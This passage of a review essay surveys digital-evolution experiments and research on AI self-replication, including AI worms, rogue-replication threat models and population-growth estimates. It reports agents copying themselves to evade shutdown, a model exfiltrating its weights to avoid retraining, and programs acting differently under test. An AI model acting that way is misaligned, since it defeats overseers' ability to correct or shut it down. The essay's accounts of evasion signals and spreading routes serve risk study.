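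When new warriors had to beat only the latest champion, the champions often formed loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Adding earlier champions as opponents, up to ten in all, reduced the number of loops by 77 percent. Similarly, in Avida, hosts could not go back to old operations because the parasites kept their old abilities.

Only the warriors evolve in these experiments. The language model, whose weights never change, generates new variants, and the researchers' software selects among them. In the experiments with self-replicating language models, by contrast, the models themselves are the replicators. The contest is also one-sided, because each new warrior faces earlier champions that no longer change, rather than a second lineage that can respond. Digital Red Queen therefore captures the pressure to keep improving against new opponents, but it is not a full arms race.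 Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many programs evolve at the same time in future work.

### Programs that began to copy themselves

Tierra and Avida started with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with 131,072 random strings of 64 characters in a language with ten instructions. They repeatedly joined two strings, ran them as one program that could overwrite parts of itself, and separated the halves. They set no goal, and the language had no command that copied a whole program. Stable self-copying programs nevertheless appeared within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs.

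Whether self-copying programs arise depends heavily on the programming language. The same researchers saw none arise in a minimal language called SUBLEQ, where the shortest one people have written is much longer. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) found in *BFF* that interactions between programs were not an especially good way to produce the first replicator. The original process needed about 5 million programs on average. Purely random strings needed 29 million, but random strings with a better mixture of characters, about half of them useful for copying, needed only 94,000. Interaction was essential only for the replicator to spread. In languages like the one studied in *BFF*, self-copying programs are short and common enough to turn up by chance.

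In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) began with random 32-byte programs in the machine code of a real processor, the Z80. Programs that correctly evaluated an assigned polynomial got more chances to interact with others. The first replicators used all 32 bytes for copying and crowded out programs that could do mathematics. More compact replicators later replaced them, which left bytes free for mathematics. Selection pressure to solve the polynomials sped up this change.

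The researchers also reduced the reward for programs that used many steps on a problem. In a minority of runs, programs then evolved to behave differently during tests. One of the processor's registers usually held a nonzero number in a test but always held zero when programs interacted. Some programs used this difference to stop early in tests and save steps, but still ran their copying code outside tests.

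Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) asked in *Tapes Together Strong* whether random programs would evolve to steal energy from one another. Each program received 24 units of energy per round and spent one on every instruction. The program with more energy ran faster than its partner. A special instruction let a program take energy from its partner, but a fifth of that energy was lost in the transfer.

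Suppose copying uses 11 of each program's units and a theft takes 16. If neither program steals, each gains 13 units. If only one steals, it gains 25.8 and the other loses 3. If both steal, each gains 9.8. Each program gains more by stealing, whatever the other does, but both gain less when both steal than when neither does. With random partners and no memory of past encounters, standard theory would predict that theft takes over.

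Theft stayed rare. Even when Jha and colleagues made the stealing instruction easier to evolve, thieves averaged only about a fifth of the population. Theft wasted some of the stolen energy, but that doesn't fully explain why it was rare, because thieves were about as common when they kept 95 percent of what they took as when they kept 25 percent. Jha and colleagues think another factor is that programs can evolve how they copy themselves. In a simplified model, thieves took over if the programs' energy after an encounter determined which one reproduced. If their energy before the encounter determined it, a thief could not use its gains immediately, and honest programs took over.

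A program in these experiments counts as "cooperating" if it does not steal energy, even though it still reproduces by writing itself over its partner. The result also depends on the surroundings. When some places supplied much more energy than others, populations with random partners declined into simple programs with little energy, while populations in which programs met only their neighbours stayed complex. The experiments do not establish that competing programs generally become peaceful, and in Tierra cheaters did invade the cooperators.

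### Friendly worlds and complexity plateaus

Parasites appeared repeatedly in Tierra, which is good evidence that parasitism can evolve without anyone designing it. But Ray's rules made this possible by letting programs run one another's code, which software on an ordinary computer often cannot do freely. Jha and colleagues likewise note that their programs had unrestricted access to their partners' memory, which many real systems would not allow.

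Ray also designed Tierra so that programs could survive mutation. He argued that a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks the program, so computer viruses could copy themselves but were unlikely to evolve. Because his first design worked, he did not know which of its features were essential. Even in Tierra, whole populations often died out when mutation affected half or more of the programs in each generation.

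Language models weaken this objection. Ray estimated that some versions of Redcode, the language of Core War, have about 100 billion instructions if the numbers inside them are included, compared with Tierra's 32. Earlier researchers evolved Redcode warriors with random changes, but mostly in small memories. A language model trained on code can make useful changes to programs in a language that nobody designed for evolution.

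Continued growth in complexity has been harder to produce. Researchers call evolution open-ended if it produces new adaptations without limit, although *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that they do not fully agree on a definition. Most artificial systems reach a plateau, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025). In separate Tierra runs that favoured small programs, the programs stopped shrinking at 22, 27 or 30 instructions, however long Ray continued the runs. The smallest could copy itself in 146 steps instead of 839, but the runs that stopped at 27 or 30 never produced it. One run that favoured large programs produced some with more than 23,000 instructions, though longer programs aren't necessarily more capable.

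Some of these limits come from the worlds themselves. Avida's hosts could evolve only nine operations, and a 32-byte program has little room for anything complicated. But a larger population alone does not overcome these limits. Cicala and colleagues gave isolated populations of 524,288 programs one problem each, and the programs solved only the simplest problems. Splitting the same number of programs among 32 problems, with occasional contact between the groups, worked much better because solutions to easy problems could become starting points for harder ones. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) let evolving individuals modify their own surroundings, but that alone did not get them past the plateau.

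A plateau of this kind would not necessarily keep AI systems out of an arms race, because they start with abilities that these programs would have had to evolve. The difference in how they copy themselves is more serious. Tierra's ancestor needed memory for 80 more instructions and some processor time, and the simulation provided both on request.

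## Whether AI systems can copy themselves, and the computing it takes

Language models are much harder to copy than Tierra's programs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, reports that the weights of one open-weight model take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, or about 13 hours over a home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second. The receiving machine also needs enough memory to run the model.

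*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The weights do nothing by themselves, so the copy also includes the application code and the runtime environment, the supporting software that the code needs. An agent's copy needs the instructions that direct it too, and a machine that can run it. It can keep running only if somebody pays for the machine or the machine's owner doesn't notice.

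Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) add two requirements in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The copy must have the same functions as the original, including the potential to copy itself, or the lineage ends after one generation. It must also keep running if the original stops. The second requirement rules out any agent whose model runs only on its developer's servers, because every copy of the agent's software would stop working when the developer switched off the model. To replicate fully, such an agent would first have to obtain its model's weights.

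Air and colleagues distinguish a system's ability to replicate (whether it succeeds if it tries) from its tendency to replicate (whether it tries). The distinction was unnecessary in Tierra, where the ancestor did nothing except copy itself. Evidence that a language model can copy itself is not evidence that it will, because it can do many things that it does only when someone asks.

### Tests of the ability

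The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that cover obtaining weights, obtaining compute, installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. The leading models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and compute. They had more trouble installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

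Scores on separate steps can overstate how well a system performs the whole task. If a system completes each of four steps 60 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all four only 13 percent of the time. The scoring rule also matters. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50 percent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, but the score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A success rate of 7 percent per attempt is enough to score above 50 percent. Such a low rate may be enough for an agent that can retry for weeks, but an agent that is exposed when it fails would rarely succeed.

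Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole process at once. They combined 32 language models with the same agent software, told each agent to copy itself to a machine it could already access, and gave it ten attempts without further help. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all ten attempts about 35 percent of the time, so some of the 21 that never succeeded may also be able to copy themselves.

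These results seemed to conflict with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had found that their own, generally stronger models could complete only a few of the key tasks. The agent software may explain part of the difference, but the companies did not describe theirs in enough detail for others to repeat their tests. Pan and colleagues' task was also easier in one respect, because their agents did not have to find or pay for a machine. An earlier paper from the same university had reported success rates of 50 and 90 percent for two models. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* points to statistical gaps in that paper and notes that the copies ran on a separate filesystem. The 2025 experiments used virtual machines on a physical server, so they did not test whether a copy could establish itself on the internet.

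In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported testing whether AI models could break into deliberately weak targets and copy themselves onto them. The best open-weight model they tested succeeded in 33 percent of the attempts it did not refuse. They expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding suitable machines that are poorly protected. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls the result "more a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. His description seems fair, but a worm would be enough for an arms race, since natural selection worked on Spiegelman's RNA molecules without a planner.

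In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that runs open-weight models on the computers it takes over, which makes it a parasite, like Tierra's 45-instruction programs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm was tested in fifteen week-long trials on a deliberately vulnerable network of 33 machines. It copied itself to 20.4 of them on average and reached up to seven generations.

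The newest tests, from October 2026, used much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe tests at Anthropic of whether AI models could spread between household devices. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, each of which cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone. The model ran, but slowly. In a separate test, they put a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to resemble Android devices. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. When earlier copies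 had left them notes, these smaller models got better at setting up a working model, and their success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the past rate. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". The researchers used their own software to start the AI programs, instructed the worm to spread, and chose target machines that required no password. These are good reasons not to treat the trials as evidence of how a real outbreak would unfold, but they don't affect the TV box finding that a useful model can run on hardware costing $825 in total.

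### Whether systems try to copy themselves

By late 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, despite the large rise in their RepliBench scores. Other researchers have set up situations in which some models do try. Pan and colleagues gave agents an unrelated task in an environment that revealed a plan to shut them down. In some trials, the agent copied itself to another machine without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

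An attempt to replicate may also be an ordinary way to get a job done. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 agents under realistic work pressures. According to Air and colleagues' summary, over half of the models attempted to replicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes one type of test in which an agent has to balance the load on a service that answers users' requests. In a newer version, an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service to save resources. A human administrator might well start extra copies in the same position. The attempts are more worrying if the agent ignores a limit on how many copies it may start, because it is then putting the task above its instructions.

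This ambiguity explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Citing Pan and colleagues, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels write in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that AI systems "have already achieved self-replication without explicit prompting". This is true if "without explicit prompting" means that nobody told the agent to copy itself, but not if it means that a system in everyday use set out to multiply without researchers arranging a threat or shortage. Müller and colleagues accept that the copying so far is not a consequence of evolution, but argue that it makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible.

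People can also instruct an AI system to copy itself. Criminals already write worms, and an instruction to spread can be passed to every copy along with the weights and software. Such a system would not need to have developed a drive to survive in training. Evidence on whether AI systems try to copy themselves unprompted is therefore relevant to how a population of self-copying systems might begin by accident, but it is little help in predicting whether someone will start one on purpose.

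### Computing power as a habitat

A population of self-copying AI systems would run on chips that differ greatly in price and in how closely they are monitored. The cheapest suitable data-centre chip in Air and colleagues' tests was Nvidia's A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a single A100 ran their most successful open-weight model. One rental company listed it at $1.35 an hour in October 2026 (Mills, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, 2026). The newer H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions that month, although the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The newest chips in the table below cost several times as much (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

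| Nvidia chip | Rent per hour | Rent per week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.35 | $227 | Mills, October 2026 |
| H100 | $2.74 | $460 | EconoTimes, October 2026 |
| H200 | $3.62 | $608 | Mills, October 2026 |
| B200 | $9.52 | $1,599 | EconoTimes, November 2026 |
| B300 | $10.85 | $1,823 | EconoTimes, November 2026 |

The prices come from different kinds of sources, so only large differences between them mean much.

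The strongest models need far more than one chip. Some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan. If each parameter takes one byte, the weights alone take up 5,000 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 63 H100s. Renting those to run a single copy would cost about $173 an hour, or $29,000 a week. A model of this size has to run in a data centre, where its developer can more easily monitor it and shut it down.

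But smaller models are catching up. In Air and colleagues' tests, the newer model that ran on one A100 did at least as well as an older one that needed two H100s. At the rents in the table, the cost of that level of performance fell by three quarters, from $5.48 to $1.35 an hour. This is one comparison on one task, with about 50 attempts each, so it cannot give a general rate. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that lag holds, switching off a developer's strongest model would delay the spread of a capability by less than a year, because by then anyone could download a model that has it.

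Consumer hardware gives AI systems more places to run, and it is less closely watched. Air and colleagues note that a high-end consumer graphics card can run models with up to 40 billion parameters, and their two best small models were below that size. The TV boxes are less suitable, since it took 15 of them to run one slow copy. But no company controls all such devices, and many have weak security. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a nine-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Ordinary malware usually works only on the systems its author prepared it for, so an AI system that could adapt to unfamiliar devices would be able to spread to considerably more of them.

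### When a population of copies would grow

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the rogue replication threat model, in which agents acquire resources, spread and evade shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the result as a self-sustaining population that keeps running after its first members' task ends, without anyone's authorisation. Shutting down one copy does little to such a population. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) says that for the population to survive, copies must create new ones faster than people shut them down.

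This is the same calculation as for an infection. Let b be the number of new copies that each copy founds per week, and d the rate at which people find copies and shut them down. A copy then runs for 1/d weeks on average, and the number of successors it leaves is

R = b/d

Suppose that b is 0.5 and d is 0.25. On average, each copy runs for four weeks and leaves two successors. The population grows at a rate of b − d, or 0.25 per week, and doubles about every 2.8 weeks, so ten copies would become about 6,650 in half a year. If defenders double the shutdown rate to 0.5, each copy runs for two weeks and leaves one successor on average, and the population stops growing. At any higher shutdown rate, it shrinks. Halving b would also bring R down to one, so making it harder to start new copies can stop growth as well as finding existing ones sooner.

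Chance matters while the population is small. In the simplest model, where every copy faces the same constant rates, a lineage that starts with one copy dies out with probability d/b. That is 50 percent in the first example, even though R is two. With ten independent founders, the probability that all ten lineages die out is about one in a thousand. A few early outbreaks that died out would therefore be weak evidence that later ones will too. Even a rare tendency can matter for the same reason. If a million agents were running and one in 100,000 founded a copy outside human control, there would be ten founders.

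The founding rate, b, is the number of attempts a copy makes each week multiplied by the share that succeed. At a success rate of 33 percent, a copy has to make 1.5 attempts a week for b to be 0.5. If better defences lowered the success rate to 10 percent, b would fall to 0.15. That is below the original shutdown rate of 0.25, so the population would die out even if copies were found no faster. The 33 percent figure comes from deliberately weak targets, so 10 percent is more realistic for most of the internet, though it may still be too high.

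For the shutdown rate, Air and colleagues cite an estimate that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. If every detection ended a copy, and copies faced a constant risk of detection, d would be about 0.49 per week. Each copy would then have to make roughly one new copy every two weeks to keep the population from shrinking. In the tests, a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, which would in principle allow more than a hundred a week. The supply of machines that a copy can get into or pay for would therefore limit growth far more than the speed of copying.

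Suppose each copy in a population pays its own rent from what it earns. In this example, with invented earnings, a copy that earns $2 an hour and rents an A100 for $1.35 an hour saves $109 a week. If it has to pay one week's rent in advance for each new copy, it can afford one about every two weeks, so b is 0.48. If the rent rises to $1.60, the copy saves only $67 a week, a new one costs $269, and b falls to 0.25. A rise in rent of less than a fifth would therefore stop growth, even at the slower shutdown rate. The copies would compete for chips with everyone else who rents them.

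The number of available machines also limits the population. Suppose copies can run on 10,000 machines, and the founding rate falls in proportion to the share already occupied. At b = 0.5 and d = 0.25, growth stops when 5,000 machines are occupied, because each copy then founds only 0.25 new ones a week, which equals the rate at which copies are lost. After that, the copies compete with one another for machines, but exact copies do not evolve through this competition.

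Copies that work together could change the shape of this curve. *Ecology of AI Agents: Collaboration Creates a Population Threshold for Takeoff* (2026) concerns a threshold similar to those ecologists see in animals that hunt or defend themselves in groups. Suppose that isolated copies each produce 0.2 new ones a week, but that 100 or more can share earnings and information and produce 0.5 each. With d at 0.25, a population of ten usually dies out and one of 200 grows. Finding copies early would then be especially worthwhile, and single founders would be less dangerous than the simple model implies.

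### What helps and what hinders

Since METR set out its threat model, researchers have shown the whole process of copying in the laboratory, where earlier tests covered only parts of it, and models small enough to run on one chip can now do it. METR has also looked beyond rented computing to the AI companies' own computers. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The assessment examined the risk of rogue deployments, meaning AI systems that run without the company's permission. Such a system would have some of the world's best chips nearby and would not have to rent them, but the people best able to recognise it would be watching.

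Outside those companies, payment is an obstacle. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use. That may change, since *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes tests in which models started machines at cloud providers, and AISI found that obtaining compute was among the easier steps when tested in simplified form. Passing an identity check doesn't depend only on the model's ability, though, because a provider can demand documents or a video call, and a human accomplice can supply them.

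A population on stolen machines avoids the checks and the rental fees. Each new infection then costs an attacker nothing extra, according to Guan and colleagues. But the machine's owner pays for the electricity and could notice the language model running. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual activity on the chips and new model-serving programs among the signs that could reveal a copy. These signs are easiest to notice where nobody is supposed to be running a model, since companies that work with AI routinely move large models and run them all day. But places that don't run models seldom have the right chips. Air and colleagues report that only a small fraction of servers reachable over the internet have them now, though they expect that fraction to grow.

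Most of these conditions are reversed for household devices, which are numerous, cheap and seldom monitored, but weak. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on them to double only every few days, which they consider slow. If it doubled every three days, ten copies would still become a million in about 50 days, if there were enough vulnerable devices. At 15 devices per copy, that would take 15 million devices. The population would probably run out of devices long before anyone had switched off the last copy.

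## Whether copies would vary and pass their differences on

Exact copies do not evolve, even if some leave more successors than others. A copy might leave more successors because it ran on a faster chip, but they would not inherit the chip. If several different systems copied themselves exactly, the one that spread best would gradually replace the others, and then evolution would stop until a new variant appeared.

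New variants could come from changes to the weights, or to the instructions, stored notes and code that copies receive along with them.

### Where inherited differences could come from

People already produce variants on a large scale by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. One model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. They compared models by their published descriptions rather than their weights, and found that members of a family resembled one another but that siblings were more alike than parent and child.

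If models mutated at random, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent. For example, if each child changed a random 10 percent of its parent's traits, two siblings would differ in about 19 percent. Models on Hugging Face show the opposite pattern because developers tend to make the same changes, such as dropping languages other than English. This variation is inherited, but people make the changes and choose which models to build on.

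Two models can also be combined into a new one that inherits from both. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Ye and colleagues started with ten fine-tuned variants of a small Google model. Their software averaged the weights of two parent models in proportion to their scores, so parents that scored 60 and 40 percent would contribute in those proportions. It also made small random changes and kept mainly the models that did best on a task. Accuracy rose by up to 54.8 percent over the best of the original models.

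An agent can change while its weights stay the same. It may save notes about past tasks, write tools for itself or revise its instructions, and any copy that receives those files inherits the changes. In Anthropic's tests on household devices, notes from earlier copies helped later ones succeed more often. Inherited notes can also have unwanted effects. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent draw up strategies from three rounds of programming tasks. With these notes, it refused 54.4 percent of requests for harmful code, compared with 99.4 percent without them.

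A trait may even pass between models through training data that seems unrelated to it. In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and have it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers may then name cats as its favourite animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student can also pick up related traits.

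Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning happens. Early results suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found the effect between models with different starting weights, sizes and designs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Subliminal learning passes on traits much less reliably than copying a file does, but it could pass them to models that aren't copies of the original.

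Many of these changes are deliberate, unlike random mutations. An agent can read an error message and correct the fault, and its copies can inherit what it learned. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels expect AI to evolve quickly partly for this reason. In a press release from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming". A deliberate change can still do unintended damage, as the coding agent's notes did.

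### A language model with a genome

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden tested whether language models could evolve through their own copying errors. Most of the models were tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, because most of the experiments required training a new model for every offspring.

A language model cannot normally read its own weights, so Hintze gave each model a genome, a text of a few thousand characters. The surrounding software, which he calls the box, first runs the genome as a program that builds a new, untrained language model and trains it only to recite the genome. The box then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!" and records its output, one character at a time, as the genome of the next offspring. The cycle then repeats. The mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out how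 self-reproducing machines could use a description in these two ways, first as instructions and then as something to copy.

The model samples each character from the probabilities it has learned, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations. The box prevents models from copying their parent's weights, so offspring inherit only through the genome.

In the first test, three generations of parents produced 60 offspring, 43 of them exact copies. The other 17 all had fatal errors. One saved its trained model under a garbled name, so the box could not find it. Hintze then added text that the program ignores, where a mistake does no harm. One mutant had "evs." instead of "ever" in this text. All 20 of its offspring inherited the misspelling, and one of those offspring passed it on to all 20 of its own.

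### Selection for better copying

To see whether selection could improve such a model, Hintze deliberately built one that copied itself poorly. Its training settings came from 48 short lines of arithmetic, which he calls genes. An error in one line changed a setting slightly instead of breaking the program. Only about 5.5 percent of this ancestor's offspring were exact copies. Its genome had 2,750 characters, so if errors occurred independently at each character, it made about one error per 950 characters.

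Each generation had 100 places, and every organism received enough computing for 40 trillion arithmetic operations. If its training used C trillion of them and each offspring cost another trillion, it could produce

offspring = 40 − C, rounded down

The ancestor used 15.6 trillion on training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 organisms at random. An organism could therefore do better by copying itself more accurately or by using less on training.

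The population nearly died out at first. At 5.5 percent fidelity, exact copies would fill only five or six of the 100 places, and in generations 1 to 3 only 7 to 12 organisms could reproduce. Then two mutations spread. Each deleted a line break, which fused two genes into one unreadable line and switched both off. The first made the network slightly wider, and 12 of its carrier's 21 offspring were exact copies. The second made each training step change the weights two and a half times as much, and 21 of its carrier's 25 offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, average fidelity had reached 92 percent, or about one error every 33,000 characters. All 88 organisms that could reproduce in the last generation descended from carriers of both mutations.

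In an earlier trial, Hintze's software had favoured organisms that needed the least computing to replicate. A mutant that barely trained its model won 99 of the 100 chances to be a parent in generation 17. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population went extinct one generation later.

### What selection kept and what drifted

Hintze then followed single lineages for longer. One carried a controller, a string of 64 letters that steered a simulated agent. The agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Its sensors had a blind spot between them, so it could do this perfectly only by remembering what it had seen. The genome was designed to vary the controller but little else, changing about four of the 64 letters in each offspring. At each step, Hintze's software searched for the highest-scoring offspring that could still reproduce.

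The first controller did no better than a random one. At step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics chip, the controller was perfect. An ordinary program that mutated the letters without a language model improved about as fast. The experiment therefore shows that such a lineage can adapt, but it doesn't show that language models are especially good at it.

The parts of the genome that did not affect selection drifted. In the controller's lineage, one mutation doubled the computing needed for a copy, but selection did not act against it. Another left the genome unable to write three of the twelve letters that controllers use. A second lineage carried a short story, which shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282, partly through two deletions. Selection favoured this because a shorter genome takes fewer resources to copy. In a third lineage, 26 of 100 lines stating facts mutated within 300 steps,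 after which the model could answer 84 of the 100 questions about them.

An AI lineage could lose a habit of refusing harmful requests in the same way, unless refusing helped its copies spread. The drop in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured is a related warning, but it came from a few rounds of notes rather than many generations of selection. They also found that models became steadily less safe while training themselves on coding tasks.

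### Weights as genes

Training a new large model for every offspring would be extremely expensive. Hintze therefore also treated the weights as the genome. Each model had 10,761 weights and wrote a program that copied them, changed a few at random and saved the result. The program also contained a controller for the falling-blocks task, and models with better controllers left more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

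The controllers improved only from 50 percent to an average of 57 to 60 percent and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them. Twelve others stopped mutating because nearly every model in them had come to write a # sign in the middle of the line that changes the weights. The sign turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the line no longer changed anything. Models that copied themselves this way took over because none of their offspring had fatal mutations. When Hintze gave offspring identical to their parent a fitness of zero, all 80 new populations died out.

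Large models may tolerate random changes better than small ones. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random numbers to the weights of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more likely a change was to improve its score on a given task. But the improved models tended to do worse on other tasks, and part of the improvement came from formatting answers correctly. The tasks included mathematics, coding and chemistry, but not self-copying, which requires several skills at once. Random changes to a large model could therefore supply useful variation, but they might also gradually destroy its ability to copy itself.

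### Teaching a child

Hintze's last experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest available at 0.6 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). An offspring could not repeat that training, so it had to learn from text that its parent wrote. Hintze first fine-tuned the parent to recite a genome, because a model this small cannot compose a working one.

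The child learned the genome well, and from about one billion tokens of training onwards, most of the copies it wrote were usable. Its general knowledge was much poorer. After two billion tokens, its lead over random guessing on seven standard tests was about a third of its parent's. If every generation kept only a third of the previous generation's lead, great-grandchildren would keep less than 4 percent of the original lead.

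Making this one child took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, for $100 to $200, or three days on a high-end consumer card. Training a child on ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and training 100 of them would occupy one consumer card for about four and a half years. Copying a much larger model's weights takes minutes over a fast connection, so teaching seems an unlikely way for capable models to reproduce, at least while computing remains this expensive.

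### Fidelity and adaptability

Accurate copying preserves improvements but leaves fewer variants for selection to act on. The first two rows of this table use the numbers from Hintze's population, and the third adds a hypothetical perfect copier.

| Copy fidelity | Offspring | Exact copies | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 24 | 1.3 | 22.7 |
| 92% | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 | 0 |

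At 5.5 percent, a useful mutation is hard to keep because the next round of copying usually spoils it. At 92 percent, useful mutations can spread and some new ones still appear, but at 100 percent no new ones appear and adaptation ends.

Selection can still favour the perfect copier. If altered copies usually fail, a perfect copier leaves 25 working offspring, while one with 92 percent fidelity leaves 23. That advantage of almost 9 percent per generation would take the perfect copier from 1 percent of the population to half in about 55 generations. In a population of 100 with 92 percent fidelity, about eight organisms per generation are altered copies. If one in 1,000 of these is an improvement, one appears about every 125 generations, and the perfect copier will probably have won by then. If one in 50 is an improvement, one appears about every six generations. An improvement that raised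 reproduction by half would give its carriers 34.5 exact copies to the perfect copier's 25, so they would win unless chance removed them early. Deliberate changes should be improvements more often, so they could make variation worthwhile.

In organisms, selection usually lowers mutation rates because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. The rates stay above zero because greater accuracy takes more resources, and because chance outweighs selection when the benefit is very small. Hintze points out that a language model has no such lower limit. It can copy its weights file exactly, and this is also the method that takes the fewest resources. A population of self-copying models might therefore evolve only until it stopped mutating.

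In bacteria, selection can also raise mutation rates. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) analysed twelve populations of *E. coli* that had been evolving in a laboratory since 1988. Six had evolved much higher mutation rates. The changes responsible damaged DNA repair and probably spread because they arose in bacteria that also had very useful mutations. In three of the six populations, the rate later fell. *Mutation bias and GC content shape antimutator invasions* explains that high mutation rates do best under strong selection, and that low rates should return when selection eases.

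An arms race could keep selection strong, because the opponent keeps changing. But the bacteria's mutation rates could rise again because they never stopped mutating altogether, whereas a lineage of perfect copiers would have no mutations that could restore copying errors. Some other process would have to reintroduce variation, such as people fine-tuning the model or the model deliberately changing itself.

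A lineage can also adapt by varying some of its parts and copying the rest exactly, as Hintze's controller lineage did. Agents are well suited to this because they can copy their weights exactly while changing their notes, tools or code. Hintze also suggests, but did not test, a related method in which a model copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy on a collection of texts that it inherits and varies. He would call this "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution. It could still meet Lewontin's conditions, which do not require variation to be random.

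### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which agents rewrite the code around their model but keep the model the same. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead.

The software starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round, it chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies records of its performance on a set of programming problems, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The software then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, which it must do to produce offspring.

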